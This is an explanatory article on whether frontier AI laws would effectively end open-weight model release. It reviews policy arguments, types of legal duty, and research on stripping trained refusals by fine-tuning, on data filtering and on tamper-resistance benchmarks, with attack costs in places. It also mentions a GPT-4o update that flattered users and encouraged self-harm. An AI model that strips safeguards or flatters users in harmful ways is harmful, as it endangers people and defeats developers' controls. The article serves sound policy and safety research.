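# Whether frontier developer obligations would effectively end open-weight model release

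## Open-weight models, fine-tuning and frontier rules

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine what the model does. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps Claude's weights on its own servers and sells access to the model. In recent years, legislators in the United States and the European Union have written rules for the developers of the most capable models. Critics have repeatedly argued that a company that gives its weights away cannot meet duties to prevent later misuse, so rules that impose such duties effectively ban open release.

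### Weights, copies and compute

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with the user's input. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on the most capable models, defines a weight in similar terms, as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Because the file contains what the model has learned, anyone with a copy and the hardware to run it needs nothing further from the company that trained it.

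People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that puts few conditions on reuse. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, and some also restrict reuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives Llama as an example, because its licence is restrictive and Meta supplies code for running the model but not for training it. The difference matters for research, because nobody can repeat the training from the weights alone. It matters much less for misuse, and the legal argument is mostly about the weights.

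The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights, and users reach the model only through the developer's servers, either in an application or through an API (an interface that lets other companies' programs send requests to the model). Some hosts also sell fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies data to adapt the model and the host runs the training.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, which changes its weights. It works like the original training but on a much smaller scale. A program repeatedly shows the model examples of the desired output, measures how far the model's own output differs, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Developers fine-tune open-weight models to handle languages that large companies neglect, draft legal documents or write up medical notes. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars,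 as Bengio and colleagues note, so most of these developers had to start from someone else's model.

A derivative model is a copy, altered or not, that someone makes from published weights. Each law defines the boundaries of this category differently, and the differences matter a good deal. People alter models by fine-tuning them, merging them with other models, removing parts of the network, or storing the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper machines. The original developer is the party that trained the model, and a downstream modifier is one that alters a model it did not train. Several downstream modifiers may alter a model in succession. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes open-weight models passing through many stages of modification and redistribution, often across national borders,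 which makes it harder to work out who is accountable for a harm.

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm, such as the making of a biological weapon. Developers train some safeguards into the weights, chiefly by fine-tuning the model to refuse dangerous requests. Other safeguards operate outside the weights, such as filters on what users type and what the model answers, checks on who holds an account, and monitoring for abuse. A developer can publish its filters along with its weights, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave the filters out. A released model keeps its trained refusals, but further fine-tuning can remove them, often cheaply.

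Many legislators use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, to identify the models that concern them. California's 2025 law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and a frontier developer as whoever trains it. The count includes any fine-tuning that the developer itself adds later. The largest version of Llama 3.1, the strongest open-weight model of mid-2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well under half the threshold, according to the Meta figure in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. In mid-2024, 10^26 FLOP cost roughly $100 million.

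Compute is easy to measure, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. Understanding AI pointed out that developers were already producing mid-sized models that outperformed the largest models of the previous generation. The law does not cover models below the compute threshold, however capable they are, so it does not affect some open releases.

### What a host can do and a publisher cannot

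In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. That August, the company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues, who compare the two cases, put its downloads from Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, at over 3 million a month. If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have done little more than publish a better model and ask people to switch.

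A host has four powers that a publisher of weights gives up:

- It can refuse users. A host can check who its customers are and close the accounts of those who break its terms, whereas published weights are available to everyone at once.
- It can watch for misuse. Every request passes through the host's servers, so the host can look for patterns of abuse and trace them to an account. A downloaded model need not send anything back to its developer.
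- It can repair the model everywhere. A host changes the model on its own servers and all its users get the fix. When a publisher puts out a corrected version, downstream developers may never adopt it, and people who want the flaw will keep the old one.
- It can withdraw the model. If no repair works, the host can stop serving it.

These powers are limited because a host sees only a narrow part of what customers do with the model's answers, and researchers have used hosts' own fine-tuning services to get past safeguards. A publisher of open weights can choose the training data, test altered versions before release, offer the model as a hosted service for a while first, attach licence terms, and ask platforms to take down harmful derivatives. But it cannot act on a copy that somebody else already holds, and most of the feared misuse would involve such copies.

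Publication is irreversible for a plain reason: downloading makes a copy. Hugging Face or GitHub can delete the page that offers a model, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual misusers. Copies remain on private disks all the same, and anyone who has one can upload it somewhere else. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants more American open-weight models rather than fewer, and he grants the point without reservation: there is no "kill switch". (Thieves could put a hosted model in the same position by stealing its weights, although nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft by December 2025.)

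A developer that hosts its model can therefore publish the weights later, but it cannot then undo the release by returning to hosting. So it has to finish its safety judgement before publishing, and that judgement has to cover the versions others may make from the model as well as the model itself.

### Benefits and risks of open release

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) set out both the benefits and the risks of open-weight release. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its GLM models. Z.AI has an interest in open release, so the framework's concessions about risk are probably more informative than its praise of openness.

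Research access is one of the main benefits of open weights. Some research on the inner mechanisms of models requires the weights, which an API does not provide. DeepSeek's release of R1, for instance, let independent researchers do safety research on a near-frontier model. Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. Auditors can compare a developer's claims with how the model behaves, and testers can attack it with the same tools a criminal would use. Tse and colleagues add that this helps only where people have the skill and coordination to act on what they find.

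The competition argument for open weights predates the framework. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, argued in July 2024 that open weights let smaller companies bring their ideas to market. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote the same week that they keep power from concentrating in a few firms. The most practical benefit is privacy. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and the model works without an internet connection. Hedlin reports that businesses like open-weight models because they offer this kind of control over data and are often cheaper.

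Tse and colleagues divide the risks into misuse and accident. The misuse risks arise because the developer can no longer see what people do with the model, stop them from stripping its safeguards, or keep in place the hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated. Size gives some protection at the frontier, because running and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of hardware and expertise. But that protection is limited, because one capable team can strip the safeguards and upload the result, after which ordinary users need only download it.

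Open-weight models can also cause harm by accident. Someone who fine-tunes a model on harmless data can weaken its safeguards without noticing, and a flaw in a popular model passes into the products built on it. The framework leaves out the risk that humans lose control of AI systems, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than hosting does. It is stricter on misuse than one might expect from a company that publishes weights, holding that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

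A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds to the baseline of what people could already do, so a model that only matches others already on the web adds little. Bengio and colleagues warn that many such additions, each acceptable by itself, can amount to a large increase over time. The baseline also moves quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. By July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, a figure Hedlin cites.

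Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be responsible when a third party alters a published model and does harm with it, and Tse and colleagues treat this as an open question. Legislators have had to pick an answer or write laws that avoid the question.

### The dispute over frontier AI laws

Frontier AI laws put duties on the developers of the most capable models to prevent catastrophes involving mass-casualty weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. These duties range from publishing a safety plan to getting approval before release. The dispute over open weights developed around SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024. Its duties extended to derivatives that other people made by fine-tuning. The venture capital firm a16z wrote that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development", as Goldman (2024) reported in *California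 AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. Meta's chief scientist Yann LeCun also opposed it, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, supported it. Wiener said he did not want to shut down open source. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and a year later signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. The dispute resumed at the federal level in July 2026, when Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic had not signed when Masnick wrote about the letter on the technology site Techdirt. By early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals in Congress, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. That same week, a software trade group urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights,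 according to Dille (2026) in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

The question is whether frontier developer laws, as drafted, amount to a de facto ban on open-weight release. A de facto ban does not forbid open release, but it leaves developers no way, or no prudent way, to publish their weights lawfully.

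## The argument that frontier rules amount to a ban

SB 1047's opponents gave many reasons for thinking that it would end open-weight release, and most of them fit into one chain. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, compressed it into two sentences of a letter to Wiener, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. The bill would hold a model's original developer liable when somebody else misused it, she wrote, and the "natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models". Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

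1. The rules make a developer answerable for what other people do with its model and with derivatives of it.
2. A developer that publishes weights cannot control what those people do.
3. So it cannot meet the duty, or cannot know whether it has met it.
4. Because it faces penalties for failing, it will not publish.

Few people contest premise 2. Even *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper that seeks a middle course on openness, accepts it. But the word "answerable" in premise 1 is ambiguous. A law might require a developer to prevent all serious misuse, to take sensible precautions against it, or just to tell the public what precautions it took. A developer with no control over strangers' copies cannot meet the first requirement, but it can meet the other two. So premise 3 follows only on some meanings of "answerable", and the critics of SB 1047 did not all mean the same thing by it.

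### Howard, Ng and Askonas

Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI lab Answer.AI and co-wrote an early paper on fine-tuning language models, opposes the policy behind premise 1 because he thinks legislators should regulate applications of AI, not the models themselves. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, his submission to the bill's authors, Howard (2024) compared a model to a web browser or a word processor, whose maker cannot ensure that nobody uses it to do harm. He expected that if the law made toolmakers liable anyway, only big companies with well-funded legal teams would keep making such tools.

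*What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) distinguishes release, which means handing over weights and code, from deployment, which means running a system that uses them. Because weights do nothing until someone runs them, Howard would put the duties on deployers. A deployer can test the whole system, monitor its inputs and outputs, and have a person check its decisions.

Howard's main example was Qwen 2, which Alibaba had trained to give the Chinese government's line on Taiwan and Xinjiang. Other developers made a derivative called Dolphin, using about 0.03% of the original's training time, and it answered the same questions quite differently. Wiener had recently said that an original developer would no longer be liable once somebody fine-tuned its model with more than 25% of the original computation. Howard pointed out that under that rule Alibaba would have been responsible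 for Dolphin's behaviour, even though it had trained its own model to do the opposite.

Howard concluded that a developer who must show a model is safe before releasing it cannot release it at all. But he read the bill's definition of an AI model as leaving out nearly all large models, and he warned of a complete block only if legislators or courts widened that definition. He also overstated one step of his argument when he said that developers can put safeguards into a system but have no equivalent for a model. Developers do train refusals into a model's weights, even if others can remove them.

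Howard concedes that another developer could always strip out a deployed system's safeguards, and that regulation can only define what is legal. His remedy therefore relies on punishing offenders afterwards. That helps a good deal against fraud or racial profiling, but much less against an engineered pandemic, which is the sort of harm that frontier laws are meant to address. A legislator could accept everything Howard says about weights and still want some duty to apply before release.

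Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, used the example of an electric motor to make a similar case in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024). The same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law held motor makers liable for the bombs, he argued, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. He read SB 1047 as exposing developers to liability if someone used their model to do, for instance, $500 million of damage, and he thought it practically impossible for any developer to rule that out.

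Ng added that there was no known defence against fine-tuning away an open model's trained refusals, and that attackers also kept getting past the safeguards of hosted models. The second point weakens the argument. If no developer can guarantee a harmless model, a law requiring that guarantee would end hosted models too, so it would be wrong to call it a ban on open weights in particular.

In a later letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng (2024) turned to a different complaint, that developers could not know what safeguards the law required. He quoted a draft that required protections against misuse and "unsafe post-training modifications" of a model and of "all covered model derivatives". The protections had to be "appropriate" to the risk, including the risk from sophisticated attackers. Ng wrote that leading researchers did not agree on what would be appropriate,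 yet developers would have to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. He imagined a company that takes what it honestly believes are reasonable safeguards, and a prosecutor who persuades a jury years later that they were not. He thought some developers would pay for lawyers and consultants, and others would not release their most advanced products.

The shortest version of this argument comes from Jon Askonas, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a page against the bill by the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, quotes him as saying that open-source developers would assume "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model" and would then depend on regulators to decide which harms were unreasonable.

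"Indefinite" is the strongest word in Askonas's sentence. A publisher cannot withdraw its weights, so its exposure has no end date and the number of copies has no limit. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 derivatives of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). "Any" is weaker, and Askonas himself qualifies it. If regulators have to decide which harms are unreasonable, the developer is not liable for all of them, and his complaint is much the same as Ng's, that the developer cannot tell beforehand where regulators will draw the line.

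The AI Frontiers essay applies the argument to the laws and bills that came after SB 1047. It says that open developers whose models exceed a threshold face uncertain liability "with no clear path to compliance", because legislators, agencies and courts disagree about what reasonable care requires. Hosts, who keep custody of their models, can comply more easily. This claim is more modest than the claim of a ban and easier to defend, since the same rule can burden a publisher of weights more than a host.

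Premise 4 is a forecast about how companies would behave, and in 2024 there was little evidence to test it against. The libertarian magazine Reason predicted that developers would probably keep their models closed. Howard expected the work to move out of California. Wiener replied that the duties applied to anyone doing business in the state, wherever they trained the model. Lofgren's best evidence was that Meta had just withheld its multimodal models from Europe because of the rules there.

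Companies also withhold weights for reasons unrelated to liability. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reported that the leading American labs do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, in which a competitor trains a smaller model to reproduce a stronger one's behaviour. A lab that withholds its weights after a law passes might well have done so without the law.

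### Four meanings of "effectively end"

Critics who say that a law would effectively end open release may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

In the most literal sense, a ban leaves no lawful way to publish. Howard's claim about showing a model to be safe concerns this kind of ban. Checking it means reading the statute to see whether a publisher of weights could meet every requirement. Predictions about how companies will behave are irrelevant, because a developer that publishes anyway is breaking the law.

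A law may also leave open-weight release legal but so risky that no prudent lawyer would advise it, which is the situation Ng and Askonas describe. The developer could publish and might well win in court, but it would risk a large penalty if a jury decided against it. The evidence for this effect includes not only the law's wording but also the size of the penalties, who can sue, how courts read similar duties and what developers do.

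A third claim is that open release may end only above some line of compute or capability. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". This claim concerns scope, and it still needs one of the first two claims to explain why release would end above the line. The position of the line also changes in practice. The letter complained that computing gets cheaper so fast that a rival could train a similar model six months later for less than the bill's $100 million threshold and escape regulation altogether. This criticism also suggests that a given level of capability would not stay closed for long.

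The mildest meaning is that publishing costs more and takes longer. The coalition letter objects to fees and to having to follow safety guidance from several sources, and Howard listed audits and legal advice. These costs could stop a university or a small company from publishing, but are unlikely to stop a firm that has just spent $100 million on training. Only the first two meanings amount to a de facto ban, either on all models or on those above a threshold. Added cost and delay may be bad policy, but a developer that pays and waits can still publish.

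### Six kinds of duty

Whether the argument holds depends mostly on what a law requires developers to do. Frontier laws and bills contain six kinds of duty, and each has different consequences for a developer that publishes its model's weights.

| Duty | What the developer must do | Can a publisher of weights do it? | Premises engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Publish a safety plan; report test results and incidents | Yes, except for misuse it cannot see | None, unless it must report on derivatives (then 1 and 2) |
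| Test | Measure dangerous capabilities before release, including after trial fine-tuning | Yes | None, if the duty stops at release |
| Take care | Adopt reasonable safeguards against misuse and alteration | Yes, but without certainty that a court will agree | 1 in part; 3, because it cannot know; 4 |
| Guarantee an outcome | Certify that serious harm will not happen, or pay for it if it does | It can pay, but cannot honestly certify | All four |
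| Keep control | Monitor use; recall the model or shut it down | Only for copies it runs itself | All four if the duty covers released copies; otherwise none |
| Obtain approval | Get clearance before release | It can apply, and the government decides | None needed |

Premise 1 is false for most disclosure and testing duties. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes a typical disclosure duty in a 2026 federal draft, which would require large frontier developers to post a framework covering their risk thresholds, mitigations, security and internal governance, and to review it every year. All of this concerns the developer's own conduct. *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 blog essay on dri.es, notes that open weights divide control among several parties but leave the developer in charge of training, capability testing and documentation, which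 are what disclosure and testing duties cover. Even the AI Frontiers essay, which opposes most restrictions, would accept outside evaluation before release and a written account of the decision to publish.

Incident reporting is a partial exception. Chamber of Progress objected that SB 1047 made original developers report safety incidents involving derivatives as well as their own models. A developer can report the derivative incidents it hears about, but if it were legally required to discover them, it would need monitoring that it does not have.

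Whether mandatory testing amounts to a ban depends largely on what happens after a bad result. In July 2026 Anthropic said it did not want a ban on open-weight models as a category but did want mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. In the full headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) added that the company just wanted to ban everything that made them good. Developers who only had to run the tests and publish the results could still release weights, but a requirement to pass would be a form of approval. Passing would be harder for an open-weight model than for a hosted one if the examiners also tested fine-tuned copies.

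Premise 1 is partly true of duties to take care. The developer has to consider what strangers may do with the model, but it breaks the law only if its own precautions fall short. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, reads the final bill as imposing a duty of this kind, which required a developer to explain in its safety plan how it dealt with the risks of later modification, and to take reasonable care in its testing to establish that the remaining risk was not unreasonable. This refutes the version of premise 3 in which developers cannot meet their obligations, but not the version in which they cannot know whether they have met them. Mowshowitz and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed about how serious that uncertainty is.

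A duty to guarantee an outcome comes closest to what the critics feared. Chamber of Progress quotes an early draft of SB 1047 in which a developer had to affirm that its model "does not have a hazardous capability" and would not come close to having one. Signatories of the coalition letter objected that developers would have to give this guarantee before training started. In the bill, however, the provision was a "limited duty exemption". A developer that could give the guarantee was exempt from most of the other duties, and one that could not had to take precautions instead. On that reading, developers did not have to give the guarantee in order to publish a model.

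Strict liability also requires a guarantee from the developer, but the guarantee is to pay for harm, however careful the developer was. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argued that California should have gone further than SB 1047 and adopted strict liability for frontier systems, on the ground that nobody yet knows how to build highly reliable ones. Such a rule would remove Ng's worry about juries second-guessing a developer's precautions, since precautions would no longer affect liability. Publishing would remain lawful, but whether any company would accept the liability is a question for premise 4. For a model that might help to cause a catastrophe, the answer could easily be no.

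Whether a shutdown requirement amounts to a ban on open-weight release can depend on which copies of a model it covers. Lofgren warned that SB 1047 required a "kill switch" that would let developers turn off their systems at any time, and that no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could switch off. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that the duty covered only models in the developer's possession and ended once the developer had open-sourced them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee read it the same way. Without that limit, the requirement would have amounted to a ban, as critics argued, because no developer could shut down copies of weights it had already released.

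An approval rule can end open release whether or not the four premises hold, because a government can refuse permission instead of leaving developers to decide against release out of worry about what strangers might do. In August 2026, Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argued for outlawing open-weight models that had failed a safety assessment, reasoning that American law can reach the model-sharing sites and cloud companies through which most users get them. This would be a ban on the models that fail, as its supporters say. How much open release would survive depends on the standard for passing. The AI Frontiers essay mentions repeated bipartisan proposals in Congress that would license only low-risk frontier models for open release.

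The argument has to be judged law by law, and often duty by duty, because legislators tend to put several kinds of duty into one bill. SB 1047 combined safety protocols, a shutdown capability, risk assessments, reasonable safeguards and outside audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 53. A Senate draft of September 2026 paired a duty of care with a government power to block models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A defender of such a bill can point to its mild duties while a critic points to its harsh ones, and both can be describing it accurately. Whether the bill amounts to a ban depends on the harshest duty that applies to open release, because meeting the easier duties doesn't help a developer that cannot meet that one.

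Legislators can also change who owes a duty. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that obligations should follow what an actor knows and controls, and gives an example from outside AI. In 2025 California passed a law requiring operating system providers to ask for a user's age when the user sets up an account. Volunteers who maintain versions of Linux, a free operating system, often have no accounts through which to ask, and they warned that they could not comply. Legislators then revised the law to exempt anyone who distributes software under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it.

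The exemption made Premise 1 false for those volunteers and did little to undermine the law's purpose, since the age rule still applied to products such as iOS and Windows. The same exemption in a frontier law would undermine its purpose more, because it would cover every open-weight model with a sufficiently permissive licence, including any that could help someone make a biological weapon.

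## What a developer can control once weights are public

Premise 2 is true as a claim about use, because a developer that publishes weights cannot control what other people do with them. But what people can do with a model also depends on its capabilities, and the developer determines many of those before publication. Leaving out a capability or training it away gives the developer some control, even over copies it will never see, if restoring that capability takes a lot of money, data and skill, but makes little difference if a modifier can restore it easily.

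### Trained refusals and attempts to harden them

Researchers have shown many times since 2023 that further training can remove a model's trained refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A model retrained this way usually keeps most of its other abilities, probably because safety training mostly changes whether a model uses the knowledge in its weights, rather than removing that knowledge.

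Several research groups have tried to train refusals that are harder to remove. Some methods simulate an attack during training and adjust the weights so that the attack works less well. Others disrupt the model's internal processing of dangerous requests. Papers introducing these methods often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other teams attacked the same methods, the best methods held for only several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights based on a batch of examples, according to the review by Casper and colleagues. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats that figure. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

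The two sets of results differ partly because each team chose its own attacks and measures. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering and tuned most of the attacks to each model. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability, since a model that complies with every request but can no longer reason well poses little threat. In the worst case, all 21 models scored above 0.74.

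Five of those models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had already hardened. One of the five lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but its general ability had fallen from about 0.45 to 0.18 on the same test before anyone attacked it. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood a full-strength attack.

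The defences did better against a much weaker attack, in which harmful examples made up a small part of the data and training stopped early. After some tuning, one of them cut a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. That attack looks more like an accident than the work of a determined criminal, so hardening may still be worth doing for businesses that weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but in preliminary tests two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, were about as easy to alter.

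A developer that relies on refusals therefore has very little control over the model that a determined modifier ends up with. It has to assume that the refusals will be gone in any serious misuse.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A refusal hides an ability that the model still has. A developer can instead try to stop the model from acquiring the ability by removing dangerous text from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about dangerous biology. A keyword list flagged suspect documents. In the milder of two versions of the filter, a small classifier then picked out some harmless flagged documents to keep. The filtering removed at most about 9% of documents and used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

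The researchers tested the models with questions about specialist biology that is fairly harmless in itself but overlaps with what a weapon-maker would need. They did not test whether anyone could make a weapon. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the unfiltered one, in one format no better than chance, but about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid safeguards added after training, but it restored none of the filtered knowledge.

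This is the best evidence that a developer can influence what strangers get from its weights, but the extent of that influence is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms, and it is only about one part in 1,800 of the text they used to train the models. Their attacks took around 17 hours on two high-end processors. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which tested filtering on protein models, prices such a processor at $5 an hour and estimates that a single attack on the filter costs about $50. At the same hourly rate, an attack like O'Brien and colleagues' would cost less than $200.

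Computing power is no obstacle to anyone who already knows how to fine-tune a model, but O'Brien and colleagues think data may be. The documents and test questions they used had cost another team more than $200,000 to assemble, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably be harder to put together. Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, say nobody yet knows whether data is a serious bottleneck. A lack of data would stop a novice more surely than an expert team, which is useful because models help novices most. That advantage would end if an expert team published what it made.

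Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer to each, and the filtered models did well. A safeguard added after training blocked this, but no combination of safeguards held when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the documents. A person who already has the right documents needs the model less. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model that lacks knowledge of a field would also be worse at finding and using documents about it, as human laypeople are, but they know of no direct test on large models.

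The method also seems to work for some abilities and not others. It works best on factual knowledge that comes from a small, recognisable part of the training data, as much of virology does. It does not reliably stop a model from being abusive or complying with harmful requests, because a model can pick up these tendencies from almost anything. Hacking is a harder case than either, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question. Attackers need much of the same knowledge of software as defenders and ordinary programmers, so a company that wants to publish a good programming model cannot reasonably leave that knowledge out.

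Results can also depend on how thoroughly a developer filters. OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss for hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that the model did about as well in biology as a comparable OpenAI model without that cut. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the data is much milder than removing it, but outsiders can learn little from a developer's statement that it filtered its data.

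### Newer methods from 2026

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed medical documents from the training data. Every 50 training steps, they also used some of the removed documents to adjust the weights so that the model became worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring the model up to the level of one trained on unfiltered data.

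For a model of about a billion weights, the attack took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. For a model a ninth of that size, the ratio was only three. The advantage therefore grew with scale, which is encouraging because most safeguards have not improved with size. But 2 million tokens is about one ten-thousandth of the larger model's training data. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack well past that point, the model ended up no worse at medical questions than one protected by finer-grained filtering.

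Ordinary filtering also lasted much longer in one study than in the other, 300 million tokens compared with 100,000. Most of the difference presumably comes from what each team measured. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to specialist questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text. Their models also differed in size. A rule that set a durability standard would have to specify a test, and the choice of test could change the result by a factor of thousands.

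A developer can also let the model learn the dangerous material but keep it in a separate part of the network. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with a removable module for each of several subjects, such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Deleting a module removed most of what the model knew about that subject and left its other knowledge largely intact. In models of up to 5 billion weights, this worked about as well as filtering and resisted fine-tuning better than attempts to erase knowledge after training. However, the researchers gave their attacker only about half a million tokens, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge.

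Modules are commercially attractive to a developer that both sells access and publishes weights. If it uses filtering, it must either give everyone a weaker model or train two models. With modules it can train once, as *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes, then publish the version without the dangerous parts and keep the full one for authorised users. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) addresses a related problem, how to prepare a model before release so that it resists learning forbidden abilities later, and describes the problem as largely unexplored.

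Apart from OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, none of these experiments with training data or modules used a model with more than 6.9 billion weights, a small fraction of the size of the largest Llama 3.1. Larger models may learn more from the harmless text that remains, but both Roland and colleagues and the protein study found that removal had a stronger effect in larger models. Only the big developers can afford the training runs needed to settle this.

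### Testing what a modifier could achieve

If a developer cannot be sure that its safeguards will survive, it can ask how dangerous the model would be without them. Few developers have reported doing so. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, none mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only gpt-oss came with tests of deliberately altered versions. (The others may have run such tests without saying so.)

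OpenAI's assessment, which Wallace and colleagues describe, assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch. The company brought gpt-oss's refusal rate close to zero with little loss of ability, and also tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It then compared the results with three strong open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3) and with o3, its own hosted model.

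The comparison with o3 was meant to show absolute risk. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, which in biology means being able to give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two were about equal. In hacking, gpt-oss never did better than o3, and the extra training hardly helped. Neither model could get through any of the simulated computer networks without hints.

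The comparison with the other open-weight models, which measured marginal risk, was less reassuring. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology and beat DeepSeek R1 by about three to five points on the outside tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing the model might add a little to what people could already do in biology, without advancing the frontier much. The finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

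OpenAI's tests may have overstated or understated the risk from gpt-oss. OpenAI did not give the rival models the same hostile training, so it probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. But it used fairly simple tools and small datasets, and it did not try restoring the biology documents it had filtered out, so a determined attacker might get further than OpenAI did. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the real steps of an attack. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although it had outside groups comment on the work.

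A larger problem is that the reassuring result depended on gpt-oss being weaker than the frontier. When it was released, OpenAI was already treating a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A hosted model rated High can still be sold behind filters and account checks, but an open-weight model of the same ability could not pass the test that gpt-oss passed. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach that level if progress continued, and they warned developers not to look at marginal risk alone, because small increases accumulate.

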